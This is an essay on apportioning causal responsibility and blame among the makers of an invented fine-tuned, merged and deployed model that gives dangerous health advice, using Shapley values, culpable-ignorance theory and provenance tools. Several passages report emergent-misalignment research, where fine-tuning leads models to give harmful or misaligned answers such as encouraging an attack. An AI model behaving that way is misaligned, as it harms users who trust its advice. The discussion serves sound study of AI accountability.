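Suzy's throw passes the test because the bottle's breaking depends on it if we suppose that Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw fails, even though the breaking would depend on it if Suzy didn't throw. His throw can break the bottle only if his rock hits it, and in reality it did not. When we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole even if he throws and Suzy doesn't.

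In the chain, the Merger's step passes if we suppose that the Deployer stayed out, because the rate is then 8 with the Merger and 2 without it. The Deployer's step passes if we suppose that the Merger stayed out, because the rate is then 4 with the Deployer and 2 without it. The NESS test gives the same results.

Chockler and Halpern use the number of changes we had to suppose as a measure of how critical a cause was:

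degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is already critical, so k is 0 and each of these voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is critical, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. An act that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

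The Developer and the Tuner each get a degree of 1, because the harm already depends on each of them. The Merger and the Deployer each get 1/2, because the harm would depend on either of them only after one other maker dropped out. These degrees add up to 3, and the formula doesn't require them to total 1, so they are not shares. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the measure also loses information, because it records only the smallest set of changes that would matter and ignores how many such sets a person belongs to.

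The results also depend heavily on where we draw the line between harm and no harm. The same eight rates give very different degrees:

| Harm counts as occurring at | Developer | Tuner | Merger | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 dangerous answers per 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 to 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a limit of 5, the Deployer is not a cause, because the Developer, Tuner and Merger are already enough and the Deployer's step never changes the outcome. At a limit of 9, the Deployer is as critical as the Tuner. The Deployer's conduct is the same in both rows.

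The result also depends on how we describe the outcome. So far the outcome has been the existence of a system with a high rate of dangerous answers. If it is instead the injury to this one user, the Deployer may be a but-for cause, since without the app the user might never have encountered the model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that verdicts on actual causation depend on the causal model an analyst chooses and are in that sense subjective, which makes it important to ask what an appropriate model is.

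The definition of actual causation is also unsettled. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls the Halpern and Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them, besides Halpern and Pearl's own revisions. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews one refinement that takes into account what is normal, because people more readily name an unusual event as a cause. On that approach, the Tuner's wrong answers would stand out as a cause more than the Developer's publication of a working model.

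### Dividing the rate among the makers

Using the rates themselves avoids the arbitrary limit. The simplest method is to remove one later maker at a time and record how far the rate falls. Without the Tuner, the rate falls from 20 to 0, without the Merger to 4, and without the Deployer to 8. These drops of 20, 16 and 12 add up to 48, although there are only 20 dangerous answers to explain.

The total is too large because the steps amplify one another. Much of the Merger's effect depends on the Deployer also acting, and vice versa, so the method counts the same dangerous answers more than once. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that scoring a team's members by removing one at a time can assign them more blame in total than the team's whole shortfall from the best it could have done.

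The best-known alternative is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. We imagine the makers joining one after another, record how much each adds to the rate on joining, and average the results over every possible order. Three later makers can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Tuner adds | Merger adds | Deployer adds |
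|---|---|---|---|
| Tuner, Merger, Deployer | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Tuner, Deployer, Merger | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Merger, Tuner, Deployer | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Merger, Deployer, Tuner | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer, Tuner, Merger | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Deployer, Merger, Tuner | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 56 | 38 | 26 |
| Sum divided by 6 | 9.33 | 6.33 | 4.33 |

In the first row, for example, the Tuner raises the rate from 0 to 2, the Merger from 2 to 8 and the Deployer from 8 to 20. Every row adds up to 20, so the averages do too.

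These figures leave out the Developer, whose model is present in all eight versions. Suppose now that the Developer is a fourth maker, and that without its model the rate is always 0. There are 24 orders. A maker joins first in 6 of them and last in 6, and it joins immediately after any particular one or two of the others in 2. Multiplying what each maker adds by the number of orders gives:

- Developer: (2 × 2 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 6 × 20) / 24 = 148 / 24 = 6.17
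- Tuner: (2 × 2 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 6 × 20) / 24 = 148 / 24 = 6.17
- Merger: (2 × 6 + 6 × 16) / 24 = 108 / 24 = 4.5
- Deployer: (2 × 2 + 6 × 12) / 24 = 76 / 24 = 3.17

In the Tuner's line, the Tuner adds 2 when only the Developer has joined before it, 8 when the Developer and the Merger have, 4 when the Developer and the Deployer have, and 20 when it joins last. The lines leave out orders in which a maker adds nothing. The four makers' values again add up to 20, apart from rounding.

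The Shapley value is appealing because, by a theorem that Triantafyllou and colleagues restate, it is the only rule that meets three conditions at once: the scores add up to the total, members who contribute equally get equal scores, and a member's score depends only on what that member adds, never falling when those additions grow. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide a group's blameworthiness among its members for much the same reasons. Someone who drops one of the conditions can choose another rule, such as the Banzhaf index, which averages over the possible groups of other makers instead of over orders. It gives the Tuner, Merger and Deployer 8.5, 5.5 and 3.5, a total of 17.5.

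Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that a person's Shapley value can rise when that person behaves better, which is a defect in a measure of blame. Suppose the Merger in the chain picks a different merging method, so that the finished app gives 18 dangerous answers instead of 20, but the merged model without the app gives 14 instead of 8. In the six orders the Merger now adds 12, 14, 0, 0, 14 and 0 dangerous answers, so its average rises from 6.33 to 6.67 even though its choice made the app safer.

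The exact figures may therefore mean little. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) makes this point about responsibility scores in general, but notes that they can still rank causes by importance. In the chain, the ranking is more dependable than any particular share, because every method based on the rates puts the Tuner ahead of the Merger and the Merger ahead of the Deployer.

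### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

With real models, every row of a table like this would mean building another version, which for pretraining could be ruinously expensive. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose a way to estimate the comparison from a single training run. They call the result an accountability attribution score. A stage, in their method, is any set of training steps, and its effect is defined as follows:

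effect of a stage = performance of the finished model − performance it would have had if training had skipped that stage and carried out all the others

Performance is measured by the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a positive score means that the stage helped. This is the same kind of comparison as removing one maker at a time.

The method avoids retraining by using saved records of how each step in the original run changed the weights. It carries each change forward through every later step, estimating at each one whether the change would have grown, shrunk or shifted. This gives an estimate of how far the original step moved the finished weights. Multiplying that movement by how sensitive the finished model's performance is to each weight gives the step's effect, and adding up the effects of a stage's steps gives the stage's score. An investigator can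 reuse the estimated movements for new test questions.

Zhang and colleagues checked the scores by actually retraining models with a stage left out. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the estimated and real effects had an average correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then trained three larger systems in three stages each:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
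|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting abusive comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Finding enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The scores can also link a fault to particular stages of training. A model that detects abusive comments may learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. Zhang and colleagues divided the fine-tuning of one of Google's Gemma models into ten stages and scored how much each stage strengthened this kind of association. Leaving out the three stages with the highest scores weakened the association, and leaving out the two with negative scores strengthened it.

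The method relies on a straight-line approximation, which works when skipping a stage would have changed the rest of training only a little. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that grows with the square of the size of the stage's changes and exponentially with the number of training steps still to come. Late fine-tuning is therefore the easiest stage to score, and early pretraining, the Developer's work, is the hardest. Adding up the effects of separate steps can also miss interactions between them, which produce most of the harm in the invented chain. When the researchers planted harmful examples in a few batches of training data, the scores clearly identified those batches, but they worked much less well when every batch contained some harmful examples.

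The calculation also needs detailed records of the training run, which a Merger who downloads finished weights will not have. The researchers timed the method on language models with up to 410 million weights and leave open whether it can handle much larger ones. The score as defined covers only training steps, so it does not cover merging or the removal of a content filter. Zhang and colleagues warn that the scores are not definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect earlier choices about data, labelling and infrastructure.

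### From a share of the cause to a share of the blame

It is tempting to ignore that warning and use shares of causation as shares of blame. Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. Each maker's contribution is a definite share of the total harm.
2. The harm carries a fixed amount of blame.
3. Each maker deserves the same share of the blame as it has of the causation.
4. The Tuner's share of the causation is 9.33 out of 20, or about 47%.
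5. So the Tuner deserves about 47% of the blame.

The first premise is doubtful because shares depend on who is counted. Counting the Developer reduces the Tuner's share from 47% to 31%, although the Tuner did exactly the same thing. If we instead leave out the Developer and count the person who fine-tuned the role-play model that the Merger used, and assume that the Merger would have had nothing to merge without it, the values become 7.5 for the Tuner, 4.5 each for the Merger and the role-play tuner, and 3.5 for the Deployer. The Merger's share falls because the list now includes someone else, who may never have heard of the Tuner. The company that hosted the files and the user who asked the question were also necessary, and the arithmetic does not determine where the list should stop.

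A defender of shares could answer that only people who fell short of some standard of care belong on the list. That rule is sensible, but it requires us to know who was at fault before we calculate the shares, when we were supposed to use the shares to determine fault.

Shares also depend on what would have happened otherwise. The calculation assumes that without the Developer there would have been no model, but the Tuner could probably have downloaded a different base model. In experiments, identical fine-tuning has badly damaged some base models and barely affected others. The Developer's contribution was therefore close to zero if an equally susceptible replacement was available, but large if the replacement would have resisted the wrong answers.

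The third premise fails because someone can be necessary to a harm without being to blame for it. The Developer and the Tuner each get a score of 6.17 and a degree of responsibility of 1, because the harm disappears if either is absent. But the Developer's model gave no dangerous answers as released, while the Tuner trained it on wrong answers. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, Parfit gives the example of Hitler's parents, whose having a child had terrible consequences. Nobody blames them, because they could not possibly have known.

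Chockler and Halpern do not claim that their numbers measure moral blame. Their definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which they think are necessary for moral questions. They define a separate "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility a person should expect an act to have, given what the person believes beforehand. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises a further objection to Shapley values, that they may assign more blame to whoever contributed most to a shared task, even if that person's work was good.

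Parfit's draft most directly rejects the second premise, that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. Two people who shoot the same man do not each deserve half the blame a single murderer would, because one person's guilt does not reduce the other's. Likewise, if the Tuner had been reckless, learning that the Deployer was reckless too would be no reason to think better of the Tuner.

Parfit questions whether blame depends on causation at all. On the Causal View, it depends partly on how much harm a person caused. On the Kantian View, it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. Suppose two tuners publish equally careless medical models, but only one model ends up in a popular app, where it harms people. The unlucky tuner is guiltier on the Causal View, but both are equally guilty on the Kantian View. Parfit finds the Kantian View more convincing but admits that our ordinary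 reactions follow the Causal View. For example, a parent who leaves a baby alone in a bath feels very differently afterwards depending on whether the baby drowned.

Division makes more sense for money. A hospital bill has a definite total, so if several makers must pay it, their payments should add up to that total, as Shapley values do. People must still choose whom to count, but they can do so openly as a matter of fairness, without claiming to measure guilt.

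### Why small contributions still matter

The figures 20, 16 and 12, whose sum causes trouble for anyone dividing blame, are the right ones for a maker to use in deciding what to do. Parfit shows this in the chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on five "mistakes in moral mathematics". The first is to suppose that the good or harm a person does is that person's share of what the group does.

In one of his cases, it takes four people standing on a platform to work a lift that will save a hundred trapped miners. Four people are ready to do it, and a fifth could either join them or save ten people elsewhere. As one of five rescuers, the fifth would have a share of 20 lives, so going by shares, the fifth should join. Ten people would then die needlessly, because four rescuers were enough to save the miners. In another case, only four people are available, and one of them could instead save fifty people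 elsewhere. That person's share of the miners is only 25 lives, so on the same reasoning the person should leave, and the hundred miners would die.

Parfit argues that the right measure is the difference the act makes. In the second case each rescuer saves a hundred lives with the help of the others, and it does not matter that the four rescuers' counts add up to four hundred. Similarly, when the Deployer decides whether to put the merged model in an unfiltered app, it should consider the 12 extra dangerous answers per 100, because its Shapley value of 4.33 would lead it to underestimate the danger.

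The second mistake Parfit describes is ignoring what people do together. Neither of the two shooters makes a difference alone, so he argues in the book that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He defines the group responsible as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This rule is hard to apply to the invented chain. With the limit at 4 dangerous answers, the Tuner or the Developer could have prevented the harm alone, so the smallest group is either one of them and leaves out the Merger and the Deployer, who could also have prevented it together. Parfit acknowledges that his definition needs more work when there is no single smallest group.

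The remaining three mistakes are ignoring small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects. Small chances are the most relevant to AI models. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million, although reactors have many components and each can fail on any day. These engineers would cause a catastrophe fairly soon. Similarly, a tuner might raise the chance that each answer is dangerous by only one in a million. If apps built on the model answer ten million health questions a year, we should expect ten more dangerous answers every year.

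In Parfit's Harmless Torturers case, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause severe pain, so Parfit concludes that each of them acts wrongly. He also gives a similar case about helping, in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart to be shared among a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, but Parfit thinks everyone should still contribute.

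Some critics accept these conclusions but dispute the reasons for them. Shrader-Frechette (1987), with the victims of the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak in mind, agrees that people should not ignore imperceptible harms to large numbers, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for that view highly questionable. Others object to the appeal to groups. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Frank Jackson's argument that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, do not need to avoid looking only at the effects of single acts. It also reports Ben Eggleston's objection that Parfit ends up treating mere participation as morally important, which is hard to reconcile with his reasons for rejecting shares.

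Parfit came to agree with part of this criticism. In the 1988 draft he writes that the mistake was his own, and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. On this later view, a tiny increase in many people's pain is a real harm that adds up to a large total. When an outcome is overdetermined, whether a person deserves blame depends on what they had reason to believe about the effects of acting. Thinking about the group may still help people take small harms seriously.

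The dispute about imperceptible pain matters less for AI models than it might seem, because telling someone to stop taking a heart medicine does a noticeable harm, and only its probability is small. The Merger and the Deployer don't need to be judged as a group either. They looked like the two shooters only because we set a threshold of 4 dangerous answers. Given what the others did, the Merger raised the app's rate of dangerous answers by 16 in a hundred, and the Deployer raised it by 12.

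## What each maker knew or should have known

The figures of 16 and 12 come from rerunning the chain's history, which neither the Merger nor the Deployer could do. The Deployer did not know that some of the Tuner's health answers were wrong, and may never have heard of the Tuner. Most people excuse harm done in ignorance unless the person is to blame for the ignorance. Whether a maker deserves blame therefore depends on what it knew, what else it could have found out, and why it did not find out the rest.

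### Ways of not knowing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John's blame seems to depend on whether he was aware of what he was doing, why it was wrong, its possible consequences and, on some accounts, an alternative action. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was not aware of what he was doing.

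Awareness does not require proof. In an example by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. Dorfman has too little evidence to know that the powder is arsenic, but he believes it is, and he is as guilty as if he had known. Likewise, a lack of measurements does not excuse a company that believes its model gives dangerous answers.

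Ignorance can be innocent or careless. The philosophy blog post *on rosens mr skepticism* (2009) contrasts a host who poisons a guest because someone secretly put arsenic in the sugar bowl with a host who routinely keeps arsenic in unlabelled sugar bowls. The careless host made a mistake before the guest arrived. *Negligence and Culpable Ignorance* (2009), from the same blog, describes a different failure, in which people have evidence of danger when they act but do not take it in. People can also choose not to find out, often because the truth would be unwelcome. In the American drugs case United States v. Jewell, the court held that proof of such wilful ignorance was enough to establish knowledge.

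Whether the Tuner has an excuse for training its model on wrong answers depends on why it did so. It has a good excuse if someone tampered with a dataset it had good reason to trust, but none if it cancelled a medical review because it expected bad news. Philosophers disagree about the cases in between, in which the Tuner never thought of asking a doctor to check the answers, or read a sample full of errors without noticing any.

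### Whether blame must start from a knowing wrong

The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) made a careless doctor the standard example of culpable ignorance. The doctor harms a patient with a procedure after failing to read the journal that reported its danger. Not reading it was clearly a fault, and Smith asks whether the doctor is also to blame for the injury. On the view Smith calls conservative, culpable ignorance is no excuse. Moderates treat it as a partial excuse and liberals as a full one. On the liberal view, two doctors who skip the same journal are equally to blame, even if only one of them harms a patient with the procedure.

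Rosen's argument threatens even the blame for not reading the journal. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, starts from the difference between saying that an act was wrong and saying that the person is to blame for it. A sceptic can accept that people do a great deal of wrong and still doubt that we can ever say who is to blame. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs the later and fuller version of the argument, which in shortened form is:

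1. A person is to blame for a wrong act either directly or because of something earlier that led to it.
2. A person is directly to blame only for an act done in the knowledge that, all things considered, it should not be done.
3. So a person who acts in ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance is blameworthy.
4. Ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act or omission for which the person is to blame, and step 2 applies to that as well.
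5. So all blame for ignorant wrongdoing goes back to a moment at which the person knowingly did wrong.
6. We can never tell whether there was such a moment, so we should not judge.

FitzPatrick finds step 6 the easiest to reject. Rosen supports it by arguing that we cannot reliably distinguish people who knowingly act badly from people who have convinced themselves they are acting rightly. Eric Poehlman, who committed scientific fraud at the University of Vermont, told a court that altering data had come to seem right because the people in the laboratory depended on grants for their salaries. FitzPatrick answers that people often know they are acting against their own judgement, as when they eat a third helping of ice cream despite high cholesterol, and that guilt felt at the time is good evidence of this. Companies may leave better evidence, such as an unanswered message from an engineer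 asking for a medical review.

But suppose that the Tuner's staff were busy and a review never occurred to anyone. Steps 1 to 5 then excuse all of them. Most philosophers think the argument must have gone wrong somewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their replies into four groups:

- Some agree that blame requires awareness but ask for less of it. A belief at the back of the mind can be enough, and so can awareness of a risk. A Tuner who realised that answers copied from the web might be wrong would meet this condition.
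- FitzPatrick and others blame people for ignorance that comes from vices such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity, if their abilities and opportunities made it reasonable to expect better.
- Others ask whether the act shows too little concern for the people it affects. On this view, an ancient slaveholder who saw nothing wrong in beating a slave was still to blame. Most of these philosophers do excuse people who are mistaken about the facts, so they might excuse a Tuner who sincerely believed the answers were correct.
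- The boldest reply is that people can be directly to blame for something that never crossed their minds, if they should and could have thought of it. George Sher's example is a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot van, meaning to be gone for a few minutes, and forgets it during a crisis at her children's school.

The underlying disagreement is over what we can reasonably expect of people who see no reason to check. Levy (2016), in *Culpable Ignorance*, defends the view that we can expect people to improve their knowledge only when they judge that they ought to. FitzPatrick thinks it is enough that they had the opportunity to learn and wasted it through a vice. The Tuner's case may not depend on who is right, because anyone who builds a model to answer health questions knows that the answers ought to be correct. A team that knows this and checks nothing comes close to the knowing failure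 that is blameworthy even on Rosen's argument. The dispute matters more when a maker had no particular reason to think of the risk.

### The exact harm or only its kind

A maker that was knowingly careless could still object that it did not foresee the resulting harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers hold people responsible only for consequences they foresaw, while others include consequences they could reasonably have foreseen.

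Requiring actual foresight for blame awkwardly favours people who never think ahead. But Daniel Miller argues that the alternative, requiring only that the result was foreseeable, is hard to reconcile with the idea that blameless ignorance excuses. Someone might blamelessly fail to foresee a foreseeable result, and would then be to blame for it despite their blameless ignorance. A defender of foreseeability could answer that a danger someone missed through no fault of their own was not reasonably foreseeable for them.

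Philosophers also disagree about how precisely people must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. A teacher who skips preparation and then answers a question wrongly seems responsible for the error, although the teacher could not have known which question a student would ask. Manuel Vargas gives the example of Jeff, who sets out at school to become a jerk because jerks seem to succeed with girls. Years later, Jeff is cruel to employees when he lays them off. Vargas thinks we blame Jeff for this even though the young Jeff could not have foreseen it. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point, and that this is enough to make him responsible.

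Their reply raises the question of how broadly a kind of harm may be defined. Nobody in the invented chain could have foreseen that this user would stop taking this heart medicine, but the Tuner could foresee that users might get dangerous health advice. The Developer foresaw that changes might weaken its safeguards, since it warned about this. If expectations this general counted as foresight, anyone who published weights would foresee almost every later harm, and an honest warning would count against whoever gave it.

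One sensible limit is to count harm as foreseeable only if the maker could predict its kind specifically enough to know which precaution to take. A maker that expects errors in health answers has reason to get a medical review, but a general expectation that something may go wrong doesn't justify any particular precaution. By this standard, the Tuner could foresee the harm. The Developer could foresee it only if it had reason to think its model was unusually easy to damage, which it could have investigated by fine-tuning a copy on faulty answers.

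### What a simple test would have revealed

Each maker could also have asked its own model some health questions. Suppose each rate in the invented table is the chance that a single question gets a dangerous answer. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in n questions is then 1 − (1 − rate)ⁿ, and we can work out how many questions would make that chance at least 95%.

| Maker | Dangerous answers per 100 in the system it released | Questions needed |
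|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | No number is enough |
| Tuner | 2 | 149 |
| Merger | 8 | 36 |
| Deployer | 20 | 14 |

The Deployer knew least about where the model came from, but it could have found the fault most easily. It had reason to test its companion app on medical questions, even if such apps are not usually tested that way, because people tell friends about their health and the app invites users to treat it as a friend. The Deployer also knew that it was leaving off a protection, so it cannot claim that it never considered the possibility of harmful answers.

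The Tuner did test health questions, so its excuse depends on how many it asked. With 20 questions, it would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding no problem, compared with one in twenty with 149 questions. A small test that finds no problem is a weak reason to trust a model that people will consult about their medicines.

The Merger needed to ask far fewer questions than the Tuner. It had downloaded both models, so it knew what it had merged, and its incomplete list of parent models was either careless or deliberate. Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act that leaves a person ignorant of a later wrong. In Smith's cases people cause their own ignorance, whereas the Merger's list caused the Deployer's.

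The discussion so far treats each maker as one person, but a company's engineer may notice an error that the manager who approves the release never hears about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have done little work on whether and how a group can know something.

### Whether an excuse can expire

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers when Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. Suppose the Tuner's model had instead encouraged a user to attack a former friend. A Tuner who tested only health questions in early 2025 would have had no particular reason to expect this. By late 2026, *Nature* had published the finding and other researchers had built tests for it, so a Tuner who still tested only health questions would resemble Smith's doctor, who had not read the journal.

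Later work also weakens the defence that the training data looked harmless. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, and asked them eight of Betley's questions 150 times each. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) counted as misaligned. Other researchers had found about 4% after fine-tuning on deliberately flawed code. Either harmless data can also cause misalignment, or the measure also counts something milder, and a careful tuner would want to know which.

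Makers may become able to predict misalignment before they train a model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that forecasts from the training data whether misalignment will emerge, and evaluates it on 426 test cases. In a simulation from the same paper, changing the number of answers per question sixteenfold barely altered how often misalignment counted as having emerged. This suggests that a basic check does not need an enormous budget.

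There are good reasons to doubt that the excuse ended for everyone on the same date. A student who fine-tunes a model at home, unlike a doctor, has no professional duty to keep up with journals. Even the philosophers who blame people for what they should have known say this depends on a person's abilities and circumstances. The research is also mixed. Among open models, Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in very large ones, so someone fine-tuning a small model on code could read their paper and reasonably conclude that the risk was low. Domingues and colleagues add that a measured misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off. A tuner who ran a sensible test and missed the problem has a much better excuse than one who ran none.

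Ignorance stops being an excuse sooner for a company that sells health models than for a hobbyist. Someone who released a model in early 2025 should be judged by what people could know then, but keeping it online after learning of the danger is a new decision. Ignorance does not excuse the Tuner for the advice about the heart medicine, because nobody needed the 2025 research to foresee that a model trained on wrong health answers would give wrong health answers.

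### How information gets lost between makers

A maker can act only on information it receives or can recover. Hugging Face lets makers leave a model's parents blank and does not verify what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of models on the site had no parent listed.

Information can also decay when every firm passes it on honestly. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, consider a hiring tool whose developer has to explain each decision but relies on other firms' models to process the applicants' documents. An explanation here is an estimate of how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Each firm can examine only its own model closely, so the last firm has to combine its own estimate with those of its suppliers, and every estimate contains some error. For a chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues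 prove a limit of this form:

expected error ≤ cᵈ⁻¹ × e + k × (1 + c + … + cᵈ⁻²)

Here e is the error in the most upstream firm's explanation, c is how much each link can magnify the error it receives, and k reflects the new error each link adds. If c is 2 and both e and k are 1, the limit is 1 for one model, 3 for two, 7 for three and 15 for four.

In simulations with small neural networks, explanations became less accurate as chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. To reverse a decision, rejected applicants who followed the passed-along explanation would have had to change more about themselves than applicants with an explanation of the whole system. These models call one another and do not inherit weights, so the formula does not apply directly to fine-tunes and merges. In both cases, though, the problem arises because no firm can see the whole chain.

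Hopkins and colleagues also describe "hidden interactions" between distant ancestors, as when a base model and a dataset later used to fine-tune it share a source that the last developer does not know about. The Deployer is in a similar position, because the Merger's list may omit the Tuner's model. The Deployer would then have no reason, from the documentation, to test a role-play model on medicine.

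### Recovering parentage from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a model's file contains evidence of which base model it came from, even when its page does not name one. The modelDNA program samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and compares the sample with stored samples from 37 base models. This takes about two minutes and does not require a specialised processor.

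Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on models whose publishers had documented their parents. It picked the correct parent for all 13 models in the main test. None of the 107 comparisons between unrelated models reached the 0.90 probability that the program requires before it reports a parent. A result between 0.50 and 0.90 counts only as suggestive. However, if we treat the 107 comparisons as independent, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%.

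Bin Adil and Aamir chose the strict threshold because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent model. They had in mind a dispute in July 2025, when an anonymous group claimed that a Huawei model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied it, and people argued for days about the score, which is hard to interpret without knowing that unrelated models usually score about 0.3 to 0.7.

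The same samples can reveal a merge's recipe. The invented Merger's model M is the base B plus half of each fine-tuning change, t and r. Subtracting the base leaves

M − B = a × t + b × r

with a and b unknown. Suppose that at two positions t is 4 and 0, r is 0 and 2, and the merged model differs from the base by 2 and 1. Then a and b must both be ½. The program finds the best fit over about half a million positions. It subtracts the base first because fine-tunes of one base are so alike that their small differences would otherwise be lost.

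Monarch-7B is a real merge of three models, with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program estimated the shares as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar and the evidence fell below the threshold used to avoid mistaking ordinary fine-tunes for merges.

Spanner, the distance measure described earlier, works on models of different sizes and designs. It found 82 of 83 known parent–child pairs when Ritch allowed one false match per hundred unrelated pairs from different laboratories. In the pair it missed, the child was a small Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then trained by distillation. Ritch also checked 101 parents that makers had listed on Hugging Face and found two that the weights did not support. In other cases the listed parent was related, but a different model was a far closer match.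 Ritch says that these results prevent the listings from being verified, but does not say that the listings are wrong.

Neither tool can detect distillation. Ritch did not test Spanner against someone trying to hide a model's origin, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that a determined person can defeat fingerprints.

People outside the chain often have no access to the weights. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, tried to identify image generators from small sets of their pictures. They traced 551 of 576 sets from lightly altered or merged models to the right base model, but only 1 of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned for a particular style.

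### Whether not knowing the parents is now a fault

Ritch estimates that comparing a thousand models with 8 billion weights each costs about $30, not counting download time. In Catholic moral theology, ignorance is "vincible" if reasonable diligence would remove it. By that standard, a company that does not know which base model its product uses now has little excuse.

But identifying the base model may not reveal where the fault came from. A search against 37 base models could lead the Deployer to the Developer, whose model gave no dangerous answers. The search could find the Tuner's model, which introduced the fault, only if the Deployer already suspected it and supplied it as a candidate. An incomplete list of candidates can even mislead. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a merged model's true parent, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent, though the program did not report a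 merge. Not knowing the intermediate makers is therefore still easier to excuse than not knowing the base model.

The strict thresholds also suit an accuser better than a company checking its own product. If the Deployer wrongly suspects a medical fine-tune, it wastes an afternoon on extra tests, but if it misses one, a user may end up in hospital. A suggestive match should prompt the Deployer to ask questions, though not to accuse anyone, and the absence of a match should not reassure it. Not knowing the model's ancestry doesn't excuse the Deployer from testing, since fourteen health questions would probably have exposed the danger without any tracing.

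## Whether a later maker's free choice clears the earlier ones

The Deployer could probably have found the fault with fourteen health questions, and it released the app without asking them. The makers upstream have an obvious use for that fact. Somebody else, free to act differently, stood between their work and the injured user, so they may feel that the injury is no longer theirs to answer for. Set out in full, the Developer's version of the argument is:

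1. The user came to harm only because later people freely chose to use the model as they did, knowing what they were doing.
2. If a harm depends on a later person's free and informed act, nobody who acted earlier is responsible for it.
3. So the Developer is not responsible for the harm.

Criminal lawyers call a free act that comes between earlier conduct and a harm a "novus actus interveniens", Latin for "new intervening act". *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses the strict version that the jurist Glanville Williams defended, on which only "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter" and any accomplices are responsible for the result. Williams did not deny that people influence one another, but under his doctrine responsibility passes from those who acted earlier to an adult who acts with full knowledge and under no pressure. Courts apply a separate rule of superseding cause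 to claims about altered products, but a maker could escape liability under that rule and still be morally to blame.

### Whether anyone made an informed choice

Nobody forced the Tuner, the Merger or the Deployer to act, so their acts were free, but it is much less clear that they were informed. Suppose the Tuner had read the Developer's warning but did not know that some of its training answers were wrong. The Merger knew which two models it was averaging but not that one had learned from faulty answers. The Deployer knew it was leaving the filter off but may never have heard of the Tuner. The user freely decided to stop taking the medicine, but did so because of false advice.

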